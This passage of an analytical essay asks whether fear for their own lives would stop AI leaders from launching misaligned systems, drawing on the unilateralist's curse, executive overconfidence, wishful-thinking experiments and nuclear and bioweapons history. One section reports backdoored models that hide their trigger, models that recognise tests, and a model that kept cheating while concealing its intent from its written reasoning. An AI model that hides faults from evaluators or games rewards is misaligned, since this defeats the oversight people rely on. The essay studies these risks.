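If Saddam stayed in Iraq because he doubted the American threat, his wish to live gave him no reason to leave. An AI leader who is neither brave nor fanatical could likewise fail to see the danger or be unable to reduce it. The decision may fall to the people who most underestimate the danger, and the available tests may not reveal their mistake.

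### Why the least worried project launches

Suppose several projects could each launch a dangerous AI system, and each makes an honest estimate of the risk. Some estimates will be too high and some too low. The project with the lowest estimate is the most likely to launch, so the most optimistic one decides for everyone, even if the projects are right on average. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and the whole world gets colder.

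This example assumes that the true risk from AI is 20% and that each project's estimate of it has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between 10% and 30%. Each project launches if it estimates the risk at below 10%. The table, calculated from these assumptions, shows what happens as the number of projects grows.

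| Projects | Lowest estimate, on average | Chance that at least one launches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 14% | 29% |
| 5 | 8% | 58% |
| 10 | 5% | 82% |

With five projects a launch is more likely than not, although all five would refuse if they knew the true risk.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, because they want to show that the unilateralist's curse doesn't come from selfishness. Selfishness doesn't cure it either, since selfish bidders at auctions face a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item wins it and pays too much. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other bidders thought the item was worth less, and that they may include everyone else in the world who was interested in it.

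A rational bidder therefore offers less than the item seems to be worth, because winning suggests having overestimated it. A leader could likewise launch an AI only if its benefits seemed to exceed its harms by a clear margin. In the paper's example, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, the right margin is about half a standard error for two actors and one standard error for four. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* criticizes talk of the curse as if it affected all agents, when rational ones allow for it.

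Selfish leaders have as much reason as anyone to make this correction, because their own lives depend on it. But they need to know roughly how many others have considered launching and held back, and to treat that reluctance as evidence of danger. They might instead attribute it to timidity, or to the others' systems not being ready. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the full calculation, and suggest simpler rules such as a majority vote among those able to act. If the five projects in the example followed a majority vote, the chance of a launch would fall from 58% to 3% (arithmetic). A leader who thought their own judgement no better than their rivals' would be safer under the vote, but would have to let those rivals block them from collecting the prize.

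The curse weakens when projects share information. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the lowest of five estimates would average 14% instead of 8% (arithmetic). But sharing doesn't correct a mistake they all make, so if every project relies on the same flawed safety test, they will agree and all be wrong.

Having a single project with no competitors may not avoid the curse, because the project with the lowest estimate of the risk may have been selected earlier. Bostrom and colleagues note that some actors cannot take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the ability. If five companies could have built the system and the four more worried ones gave up, the remaining company is still the one with the lowest estimate. A single leader can also repeat the selection alone, by reassessing the risk every few months and launching the first time the estimate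 is low enough. Five fresh estimates with independent errors would give the same 58% chance of a launch as five projects. In practice, one leader's errors would probably persist from one estimate to the next, so the chance would be lower.

### Overconfident founders and chief executives

The calculation so far treats everyone's estimate as unbiased. People who start and run companies seem to lean towards optimism, at least about their own companies. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, asked 2,994 Americans who had recently started or bought a business to rate its odds of success from 0 to 10 in 10. The average answer was 8.1, with 81% of the owners giving at least 7 and a third giving 10. Earlier research suggested that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner.

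The owners were much less hopeful about other businesses. They gave "any business like yours" average odds of 5.9, and 68% rated their own chances above those of similar businesses, while 5% rated them below. Cooper and colleagues also checked whether the optimists had good reasons for their confidence, such as more capital, a college education or experience of owning a business. These and the other signs of preparation they measured explained about 1% of the variation in the owners' answers, so badly prepared owners were about as confident as well-prepared ones.

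Half of these owners worked 60 hours a week or more, and two-thirds had invested at least $10,000, so they had good reason to judge the odds carefully. But they answered the survey after committing themselves, typically a year into the business, and people tend to describe a choice more favorably once they have made it. Their optimism may therefore have come from starting a business rather than led them to start one. That would still be a concern for AI, since anyone in a position to launch an advanced system will already have spent years and billions of dollars on it.

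Chief executives of large companies rarely answer such questions frankly, so Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, looked at how they handled their own stock options. These options give an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. Someone whose job and wealth both depend on one company should normally cash in profitable options early to spread the risk. The paper counted chief executives as overconfident if they persistently failed to do so. The standard version of the measure covers those who kept options into the final year before expiry even though the share price was at least 40% above the fixed price.

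*Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) reports that, by that measure, about 20% of chief executives were overconfident in a sample from 1980 to 1994, and about 40% in later data. Part of the increase may only reflect more companies paying in options. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) reports that the odds of a company buying another were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive, and that investors reacted worse to those purchases.

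Malmendier and Tate argue that overconfident executives overinvest only when their company has plenty of its own cash or can borrow safely. These executives think the stock market undervalues their company, so they dislike raising money by selling new shares. Needing money from people who don't share their confidence therefore restrains them. A leader in AI with a very profitable company, or a national treasury, would not have that restraint.

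Executives may hold on to options for reasons other than overconfidence. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, note that an executive may mind risk less than most people, have hedged it in another way, know that the shares are undervalued, or have a board that forbids selling. They checked the measure against four-hour interviews that a consulting firm had held with candidates for top jobs, 67 of whom later ran public companies. The nine who counted as overconfident had scored lower on analytical skill, listening and openness to criticism. This broadly supports the measure, but nine people is a very small sample, and the interviewers had not rated overconfidence itself. Malmendier and Tate repeated their investment test on data from after 1996 and found the effect again, but they did not find it in a second dataset covering the years around the 2008 financial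 crisis.

If the pattern in the interviews is real, the leaders who most need someone to correct them are the least likely to listen. Cooper and colleagues advised entrepreneurs to seek board members and advisers who could judge their prospects with some detachment. A selfish leader should want the same detachment from an independent safety tester, but only if they think their own judgement might be wrong.

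Overconfidence persists partly because companies find it useful. Malmendier and Tate cite research linking it to more innovation, and to a higher chance that a senior executive becomes chief executive. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that overconfident chief executives can do better than others during waves of acquisitions. There seems to be a limit, since boards are more likely to dismiss very optimistic or very pessimistic chief executives than moderately optimistic ones. But boards make that correction in response to bad results, which they can see and survive. A chief executive who greatly underestimated the risk of losing control of an AI system might have a perfect record until the company lost control.

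### Money, pain and death

Most of this evidence is about money, and someone who is reckless with an investment might be much more careful with their life. The self-interest claim depends on people being more careful when their lives are at risk. It also assumes that they look more closely at the evidence of a danger when it threatens their own safety.

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested the second assumption in five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first experiment, participants saw a pattern on a screen and earned a bonus for correctly saying which of two types it was. One type brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers could not prevent the shock, so their best policy was to report what they saw. Yet they were less accurate when the pattern signalled a possible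 shock, which they tended to mistake for the harmless pattern.

The same thing happened when the threat was a loss of money, and the effect was stronger when the patterns were hard to tell apart. Raising the bonus for a correct answer, in some cases 200-fold, made no difference in the first three experiments. In the fourth, participants could take longer and gather more information, and a higher bonus helped only those who made the effort. Some people were consistently more prone to wishful thinking than others, which suggests that equally selfish leaders would differ in how much danger they saw.

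A mild shock is far less serious than death, and earlier laboratory studies of wishful thinking gave mixed results. In *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024) found a similar effect outside the laboratory, where the danger did include death. They surveyed people who were working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic and whose employers had set a date for their return. As the date approached, people became more optimistic about the extra risk of infection at work, and the size of the distortion depended on what was at stake for them. The survey covered more than 3,800 people, and those due back soon were also more pessimistic about the risks of staying at home, according to the University of Michigan's *Workers returning to the office soon become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety*. A leader close to launching an AI system might likewise come to see launching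 as safer and waiting as more dangerous.

These workers had little choice about going back. Islam (2021), in *Motivated Risk Assessments*, studied people who could choose whether to visit a coffee shop during the pandemic. They too played down the risk of infection, and they remembered their earlier assessments as lower than they had been. But Engelmann and colleagues point out that they distorted the risk to other people, not the risk to themselves. This gives the self-interest claim some support, because if leaders behave the same way, they will fool themselves about harm to the public sooner than about danger to their own lives.

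The evidence undermines the idea that fear reliably makes people judge mortal danger well, though on balance it does not show that they judge it as badly as they judge business prospects. Some people avoid finding out whether they are in danger. People with a family risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, are often reluctant to take the test for it. Some leaders might be just as reluctant to order a safety test that could force them to stop.

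### Do people believe what pays?

The American novelist Upton Sinclair wrote that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Someone who expects to become rich or powerful by building AI would like it to be safe, and may believe it is safe partly for that reason. Such motivated belief could remove the fear that the self-interest claim relies on, especially in those with the most to gain.

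The pattern experiments give this version less support than one might expect. When Engelmann and colleagues presented the same payments as gains instead of losses, the wishful thinking disappeared, and participants were if anything pessimistic. Fear seems to have distorted their judgement more than greed did. But the same paper cites research in which people deceived themselves for other reasons, either to protect their moral self-image or to persuade others. A founder has to tell recruits and investors that the project is worth joining, which is easier for someone who believes it. In a government, officials may also tell the ruler what the ruler wants to hear.

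Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, thinks self-interest is too glib an explanation of why experts disagree about AI. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he notes that many of those who worry about extinction have given up fortunes they could have made by building the technology. The sceptics do have money and power to gain, but "they have far more interest in remaining alive". He concludes that most of the disagreement is sincere and comes from different assumptions.

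One of these assumptions is about how capable AI will become. Someone who thinks progress will level off will see little to fear in AI. Another is about how society copes with new dangers. Usually people let a technology develop and deal with problems as they appear, and Nielsen grants that this has worked for thousands of inventions. A leader who expects it to work again will not see much need for caution in advance. Many people also dismiss the whole subject because they find the idea of a rogue AI implausible. Nielsen thinks this is a mistake, since he worries most about the power that AI would give to people.

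His reasoning about the sceptics assumes that high stakes make people's beliefs more accurate. The experiment with the shocks gives some reason to doubt this, since larger rewards for accuracy helped only where extra effort could make the evidence clearer. But he is surely right that motive cannot explain everything, since experts can be wrong even when they have no preferred answer. Admiral Leahy, who chaired the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, adding that he spoke "as an expert in explosives".

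A leader who is sincerely mistaken about the danger will launch just as readily as one who is self-deceived, so self-interest fails as a restraint in both cases. The sincerely mistaken leader should change their mind when new evidence would persuade a reasonable person, but the self-deceived leader needs evidence too clear to explain away, and evidence about misaligned AI is seldom that clear.

### Why misalignment may not show itself

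The usual way to check an AI system is to give it tasks and watch what it does. This works well only for faults the system has no reason to hide. A clean record is weak evidence if the system may be behaving well because it is being watched.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers then searched for inputs that made the model misbehave and trained it not to, it got better at recognising its trigger and hid the behaviour at other times. The experiment shows that a model can look well behaved after standard safety training and still have a hidden fault. Because the researchers planted the fault themselves, the result can't be used to estimate how likely one is to arise by accident.

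The International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts published in February 2026, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Developers acknowledge this difficulty in their own safety reports, some of which describe models that wrote, during a test, that they were probably being tested. A model that recognises a test is not necessarily hiding anything, but its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

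How much a leader should be reassured by passed tests depends on why tests miss misaligned systems. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned, and that one test exposes half of all misaligned systems. A pass lowers the chance to 11%. If each further test were an independent attempt, ten passes would lower it to about 0.02%. But if half of all misaligned systems recognise every test and pass it, ten passes leave the chance at 11%. A leader who sees ten passes may therefore think the risk is 0.02% when it is 11%. In Bostrom's model of a leader who can wait, the best choice is to launch earlier if the system keeps passing its tests, but this is good advice only if each new pass is further evidence that the system is aligned.

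Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, and study the activity inside a model for signs of deception. Both methods can reveal things that behaviour does not, but neither is yet dependable enough to certify that a system is safe. The written reasoning may leave out what drives the answer, and researchers can interpret only part of the activity inside a model.

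People discovered the AI incidents of 2026 through the traces they left. The incidents may convince a doubtful leader that systems can do things nobody intended, but an optimist might easily and wrongly conclude that every dangerous system will leave such traces.

### A motive without a method

A leader who does see the danger and is thoroughly frightened can order safety research, but being frightened doesn't ensure that anyone will find a technique that works. The leader may also be unable to tell whether the technique their engineers bring them works.

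In the example with steady safety progress, a leader with a background risk of 1% would launch at any risk up to 9%. Suppose the engineers propose a technique that has an even chance of working. The risk is 2% if it works and 30% if it doesn't. Without more information the risk is 16%, so the leader should refuse. The engineers then run a test that would expose a failed technique half the time, and the technique passes. The risk is now about 11%, still too high. But if the leader wrongly believes the test catches nine failures in ten, they will put the risk below 5% and launch (arithmetic).

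That leader is exactly as afraid of dying as one who refuses to launch. They differ only in how well they understand the test, which depends on their advisers, their patience with technical detail and their willingness to hear bad news. The test would have to catch at least two-thirds of failures to make the launch acceptable (arithmetic). Nobody can measure that rate directly for systems more capable than any that exist, because there are no known failures of such systems to try the test on.

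Trying harder to eliminate misbehaviour can make it harder to detect. In 2025, OpenAI researchers worked with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often revealed this in its written reasoning. When they trained it with a penalty for writing about cheating, it learned to stop mentioning its intentions but often kept cheating. A nervous leader who demanded that engineers remove every visible sign of trouble could lose the best warning available, and the engineers might honestly report success.

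Even a technique that works covers only the leader's own system. Nielsen argues that a very capable AI would make it much easier to discover cheap ways of killing huge numbers of people, such as an engineered virus. Someone else could build a system without safeguards, or remove them from an existing one. He cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt in which a few hundred dollars of retraining made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic agent. A leader with perfect control of their own AI could still die because of how someone else used another one. He adds that much alignment work speeds up the progress that creates this danger.

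A leader who understands nothing about aligning AI can still build a less capable system, cut it off from the outside world, or wait. But each of these means giving up some of the prize or the lead.

Having no good way to make an AI system safer may also change how dangerous a leader believes it is. The participants who misread the shock pattern could not prevent the shock, so an accurate answer earned them only a small bonus. A leader who can make a system safer has a strong reason to know how dangerous it is. One who sees no way to make it safer, and does not feel able to stop building it, is closer to the position of those participants and may find it easier to decide that the danger was never very large.

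## Did fear for themselves restrain leaders with earlier dangerous technologies?

Leaders have faced decisions before about whether to continue with a technology that might kill them. Their choices are better evidence about self-interest than surveys or experiments with mild electric shocks. But they usually had other motives besides fear of death, and most of the accounts come from people with a reputation to protect.

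### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air fuse too, the fire would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the danger. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated that it was "incredibly unlikely". *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) printed the 1991 interview in which Bethe told this story.

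Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in August 1946, a year after the first explosions. Very hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, which escapes without heating anything. A reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that every sufficiently violent collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion. They still found that the loss was larger than the gain at every temperature.

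The smallest margin was a factor of 1.6, according to the forum post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, and it applied only at billions of degrees. To sustain the reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. The first bomb had about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed. Konopinski and his colleagues still asked for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

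The Americans kept working on the atomic bomb in 1942 while the project's leaders waited to learn whether it was safe. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* attributes this to fear that Germany would get the bomb first. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the historian Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States investing so much without credible reports of a German project.

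Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any real chance of igniting the air or the oceans, which he called "the ultimate catastrophe". That preference corresponds to an enmity below 1 in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But stopping would not have made Compton safe, because a secret German programme could have set off the same disaster, as the philosopher Ord (2022) notes. If the danger had been real, the Americans' best protection would have been to warn the Germans about it.

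The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. She wrote, in a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which does not match Buck's text. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* also questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, since the 1946 report contains no probability estimate.

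Compton may still have told Buck that three in a million was his limit, even if nobody ever calculated the risk. If so, the limit is far too low to have come from fear for himself. A man of about 50, as he was, then faced that risk of dying from ordinary causes roughly every two hours (our calculation). For the world's population at the time, it meant an average of about 7,000 deaths. A selfish leader in Binder's model could accept a 9% risk. Compton's limit makes sense only for someone who cared about humanity, so we can learn little from it about how a selfish person would have decided.

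People often say that the scientists thought they might destroy the world and went ahead anyway. An OpenAI researcher told the story this way in 2026 when commenting on a petition about slowing AI. The forum post replies that the physicists had ruled out the danger before they tested the bomb on 16 July 1945. Bethe told Horgan that his only worry that day was that a part he had helped design would fail. But Time magazine reported that soon after the war he told senators only that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". When James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash, he thought for a moment that the air had caught fire.

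It isn't clear that any political leader weighed this risk. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists had raised it with civilian leaders in Washington. Ord credits the scientists with taking Teller's question seriously, but points out that they checked the answer in secret, without outside review, and had a motive to find the bomb safe.

### What Hitler is supposed to have felt

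Albert Speer's memoirs give the only well-known account of a tyrant hearing that a nuclear reaction might burn up the earth. Speer wrote that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of controlling such a reaction, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. In the passage that follows, which Inside Science quotes, Speer added that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the earth under his rule might become "a glowing star".

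If this is accurate, it supports the weak form of the self-interest claim. Hitler cared nothing for most of the people who would have died, but he disliked the idea of losing his own dominion. But he apparently did not dwell on it. Speer adds that Hitler joked about scientists setting the globe on fire one day and said he would certainly not live to see it.

Speer does not claim that this worry decided anything. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely because its scientists could not promise one in time for the war and the army needed the money and materials elsewhere. So we can't tell from this case whether Hitler would have dropped the project out of fear.

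The evidence is also weak. Speer published the memoirs in 1969, after twenty years in prison and 27 years after the conversation he describes. The biography *Albert Speer* (1995) shows him contradicting the memoirs' first page. He told his biographer that his father could not go to university because his grandfather had left no money, but in the memoirs the grandfather is a prosperous architect. He changed a harmless detail about his family, so he could easily have embellished a story about Hitler.

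### Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis allows a better comparison, because three leaders faced the same danger in the same week and left letters and recordings. The Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. John F. Kennedy demanded their removal and ordered a naval blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to choose between withdrawing the missiles and risking war.

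After Kennedy's death, his adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going to war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear war had been nearer one in a hundred. Kennedy was more cautious than his generals, who wanted air strikes and an invasion. He chose a blockade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. But if Sorensen's figure is right, Kennedy, who was 45 and in good political standing, accepted a very large chance of catastrophe before he found a way out.

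Neither Kennedy nor his generals knew that Soviet troops in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The Americans feared nuclear war but underestimated how close it was.

On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba and publicly thanked Kennedy for his "sense of proportion" (Khrushchev, 1962, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*). Fear of nuclear war was surely one of his reasons. But the Soviet Union was also much weaker than the United States around Cuba and in long-range missiles, and he got a promise that the Americans would not invade the island. A leader with no fear for his own life might have accepted the same terms. The retreat damaged Khrushchev at home, and his colleagues removed him two years later.

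Fidel Castro took the opposite position. In a letter dated 26 October, he told Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within one to three days, most likely air strikes but possibly a full invasion. If the Americans managed to invade, he advised, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever" (JFK Library translation). He called the solution "harsh and terrible" and said there was no other.

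People still argue over what Castro was asking for. Center for Free Cuba's *Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022), by an advocacy group opposed to the Cuban government, leaves out his condition that an invasion come first. Khrushchev also read the letter as a proposal to strike first, and he told Castro on 30 October that this would have started a world war. Castro replied the next day that he had not suggested attacking in the middle of the crisis. He said he had meant that after an invasion the Soviet Union must not wait for the Americans to use nuclear weapons first.

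The letter supports Castro's claim that his proposal was conditional on an invasion, but he was still recommending that the Soviet Union answer a conventional invasion with a nuclear attack. The Cuban writer Coyula points out in *He Failed to Immolate His People to End Yankee Imperialism* that leaders word such letters carefully to leave no doubt, which makes a wording mistake unlikely.

Castro told Khrushchev in the same exchange that the Cubans had understood a nuclear war would annihilate them, but had still not asked him to withdraw the missiles. Castro also took risks that Khrushchev did not want, ordering his anti-aircraft gunners to fire on American planes. On 28 October, Khrushchev begged him not to give the Pentagon a pretext, and Castro defended the order by saying that the flights had become a real danger (Khrushchev and Castro 1962, *Letters between Soviet Chairman Nikita Khrushchev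 and Cuban Leader Fidel Castro*).

This is the clearest case here of a ruler recommending something he expected to kill him. But his recommendation was for a situation in which American troops were already taking his country, when he would probably have lost his rule and perhaps his life anyway. He also didn't control the warheads, and giving such advice is easier than carrying it out. He may have been motivated more by desperation than by fanaticism. In 2010 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that, knowing what he now knew, the recommendation had not been worth it.

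Khrushchev, Kennedy and Castro had the same reason to fear a nuclear war, but fear did not make them equally careful. Khrushchev could give up the missiles in Cuba and go on ruling, and Kennedy could make a concession in secret. Castro thought holding back would not save him once an invasion had begun.

### Does owning the weapon make any government careful?

From 1981 onwards, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world safer, because a government that attacks a nuclear power risks its own survival. An aggressor in a conventional war can hope to lose only an army or a province, but in a nuclear war even an aggressor who expects to win cannot be sure of keeping its capital. Waltz thought this danger was so obvious that it would restrain almost any ruler, whatever their character or type of government. He noted that rulers whom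 the West called irrational had often held on to power for many years among dangerous enemies, which takes a good deal of care.

His best evidence is that no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war or even a large conventional one. China is an especially useful test because Mao had spoken lightly of nuclear war before he had a bomb. Once China had tested one, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept control of them through the chaos of the Cultural Revolution. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops killed each other on the border, but both governments then de-escalated.

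Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a book they wrote together, objected that even when leaders want to survive, the organisations that handle the weapons do not always do what those leaders want. Officers follow routines written for other situations, hide mistakes that could end their careers, and may prefer plans that give their own service a larger role. In a complicated system, small faults also combine in ways nobody foresaw.

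Sagan found his most striking evidence in the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders were very frightened. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch, and pilots started out in fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them on the runway. The next day, the Air Force carried out a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a California base where crews had put other missiles on alert for war. On 28 October, radar operators mistakenly reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida because a satellite had appeared while someone was running a test tape.

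Khrushchev's wish to avoid a war did not restrain Soviet officers in Cuba either. On 27 October they shot down an American U-2 spy plane with a missile, without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot.

Waltz and Sagan could each cite the Kargil war of 1999 as support, in which Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. Waltz stressed that the fighting stayed small and that India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control. Sagan stressed that Pakistan's generals had planned the operation with little civilian control and had apparently thought that the bomb made it safe to start.

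Waltz can answer that none of these accidents led to a nuclear explosion, and that frightened leaders had paid for many of the safeguards that prevented one. But the record is too short to prove him right. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, there would still be a 46% chance of having had none by now (arithmetic). So we could well have avoided nuclear war this long even if the world were much less careful than Waltz described.

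The claim that self-interest will restrain leaders from building misaligned AI is close to Waltz's argument, and Sagan's reply applies to it with little change. Waltz explains well why leaders would want to be careful, but Sagan gives good evidence that wanting to be careful isn't enough. Even a chief executive or president who is terrified of losing control depends on thousands of people to run the tests and report the failures.

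### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Like misaligned AI, and unlike a bomb, an infectious disease can spread back to the people who released it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but its leaders soon began a huge secret expansion of their programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

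Soviet leaders had already had a warning about smallpox. In 1971 an outbreak in the city of Aralsk, in Kazakhstan, infected ten people and killed three. It probably began when a research ship passed too close to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Officials closed off the city and vaccinated nearly everyone in it.

On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, leaked anthrax spores into the air. Ken Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat scientist, said that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it before the next shift. The Soviet government blamed infected meat and admitted 64 deaths. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues identified at least 66 deaths and showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Jeanne Guillemin, a member of the team, later counted 68. Boris Yeltsin, who had been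 the region's party chief in 1979, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

After the accident, the leadership moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and the programme continued for more than a decade. Many officials believed, or said they believed, that the United States was secretly running one too, although Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969.

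The Sverdlovsk accident is a poor test of whether fear for themselves restrained Soviet leaders, because it put none of them in danger. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, and Sverdlovsk is about 1,400 kilometres from Moscow. Smallpox is a better test because it could have spread to Moscow. The leaders had vaccines against the ordinary disease and could locate the work far away, which may have reassured them. But their scientists were also trying to make several germs harder to treat, and success would have left everyone, including the leaders, less protected by existing medicine.

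### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear bomb does not act against its owner by itself. A government can store one for decades, and it deters enemies without being used. Waltz describes caution about using nuclear weapons, but that caution did not stop governments from building more. By 1986 there were about 70,000 warheads worldwide, and governments had built them mainly because they feared for their survival. An AI system has to run to be useful, and a misaligned one could become dangerous as soon as it runs, perhaps even during training. Leaders would therefore have to show restraint when building AI, the stage at which nuclear leaders showed the least.

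Physicists could settle by calculation whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because they knew enough about the forces between nuclei to show that the reaction would die out even if they exaggerated every unknown. In a 1946 article, reprinted as Bethe (2020), Bethe checked the argument by noting that nuclear reactions go slowly even in stars. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a highly capable AI system will want. Under equally pessimistic assumptions, such a system could be fatal, so leaders have no reliable estimate of the risk and their decision depends on temperament.

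Even good physicists can miscalculate. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 5 million tons of TNT, but the explosion was three times as large. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. According to Ord, it contributed more energy than the form they were counting on.

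## Would an autocrat be more careful than a company or an elected government?

How leaders judge a danger nobody can calculate depends on their position as well as their temperament, and autocrats seem to have the most to fear. An elected president expects to leave office and usually lives comfortably afterwards, and a chief executive who loses the job keeps the shares, but a fallen dictator may be imprisoned or executed. Dictators also have long practice at staying in charge of an army strong enough to overthrow them, which is much like the problem of keeping control of AI. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015).

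### How rulers guard against their guards

Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for the steps a regime takes to prevent a military coup. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, found the same five in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria:

- Rulers fill the posts that matter most in a coup with people who share their family, tribe or religion.
- They build a second armed force alongside the regular army.
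- They set several security agencies to watch the army and each other, and give each agency its own line to the top.
- They train regular officers well in the technical side of their work.
- They find the money to pay for all this.

Training the officers is less risky than it sounds, because a skilled officer can work out how many units it would take to defeat the second army. The number is usually large, and every extra conspirator makes discovery more likely. Iraq's rulers learned the value of having several security agencies in June 1973, when Nazim Kzar, the ruling party's security chief, attempted a coup. It was badly organised and had little political support, but it nearly succeeded because he was the only security chief. Quinlivan wrote in 1999 that the regime had multiplied and reshuffled its agencies ever since.

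These methods seem to work, at least for a time. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, then none in the thirty years that Hafez al-Asad ruled. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq from 1979 until a foreign army removed him in 2003. But *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reports that although coups became rarer, rulers still faced a high risk of eventually falling to one.

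Keeping a second army makes a country's military weaker. In the three countries, the second army got the newest weapons and most of the reserves, and the two forces had trouble fighting together. Iraq's chief of staff said he did not know that the Republican Guard, Saddam's second army, was invading Kuwait in 1990. Talmadge (2015) argues in *The Dictator's Army* that rulers who fear a coup tend to promote officers for loyalty, limit training, keep decisions at the top and stop units from sharing information, all of which makes the army worse at fighting.

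This is some of the best evidence for the self-interest claim, because these rulers gave up real military power for decades to protect themselves from their own subordinates. If they treated AI the same way, they would accept a less capable system to keep control of it.

### What happens when a foreign threat grows

The same research suggests that this caution can weaken when a ruler has a dangerous rival. In the model of McMahon and Slantchev, a ruler gives an army to a general, who then decides whether to rebel. A foreign enemy attacks afterwards, whatever he decides. Let G be his chance of beating the ruler's guards and E his chance of beating the enemy. A loyal general who beats the enemy keeps a share b of the benefits of ruling. A rebel gets all of them, but he pays a cost c and has to win both fights. Loyalty is therefore worth b · E and rebellion is worth G · E − c, so the general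 stays loyal if

E · (G − b) ≤ c

In the model, a side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. Suppose the army is three times as strong as the guards, so G is 75%, and let b be 0.3 and c be 0.1. With no foreign enemy, the general rebels. If the enemy is at least 3.5 times as strong as his army (my calculation), he stays loyal, because after taking power he would have to fight a war he would probably lose.

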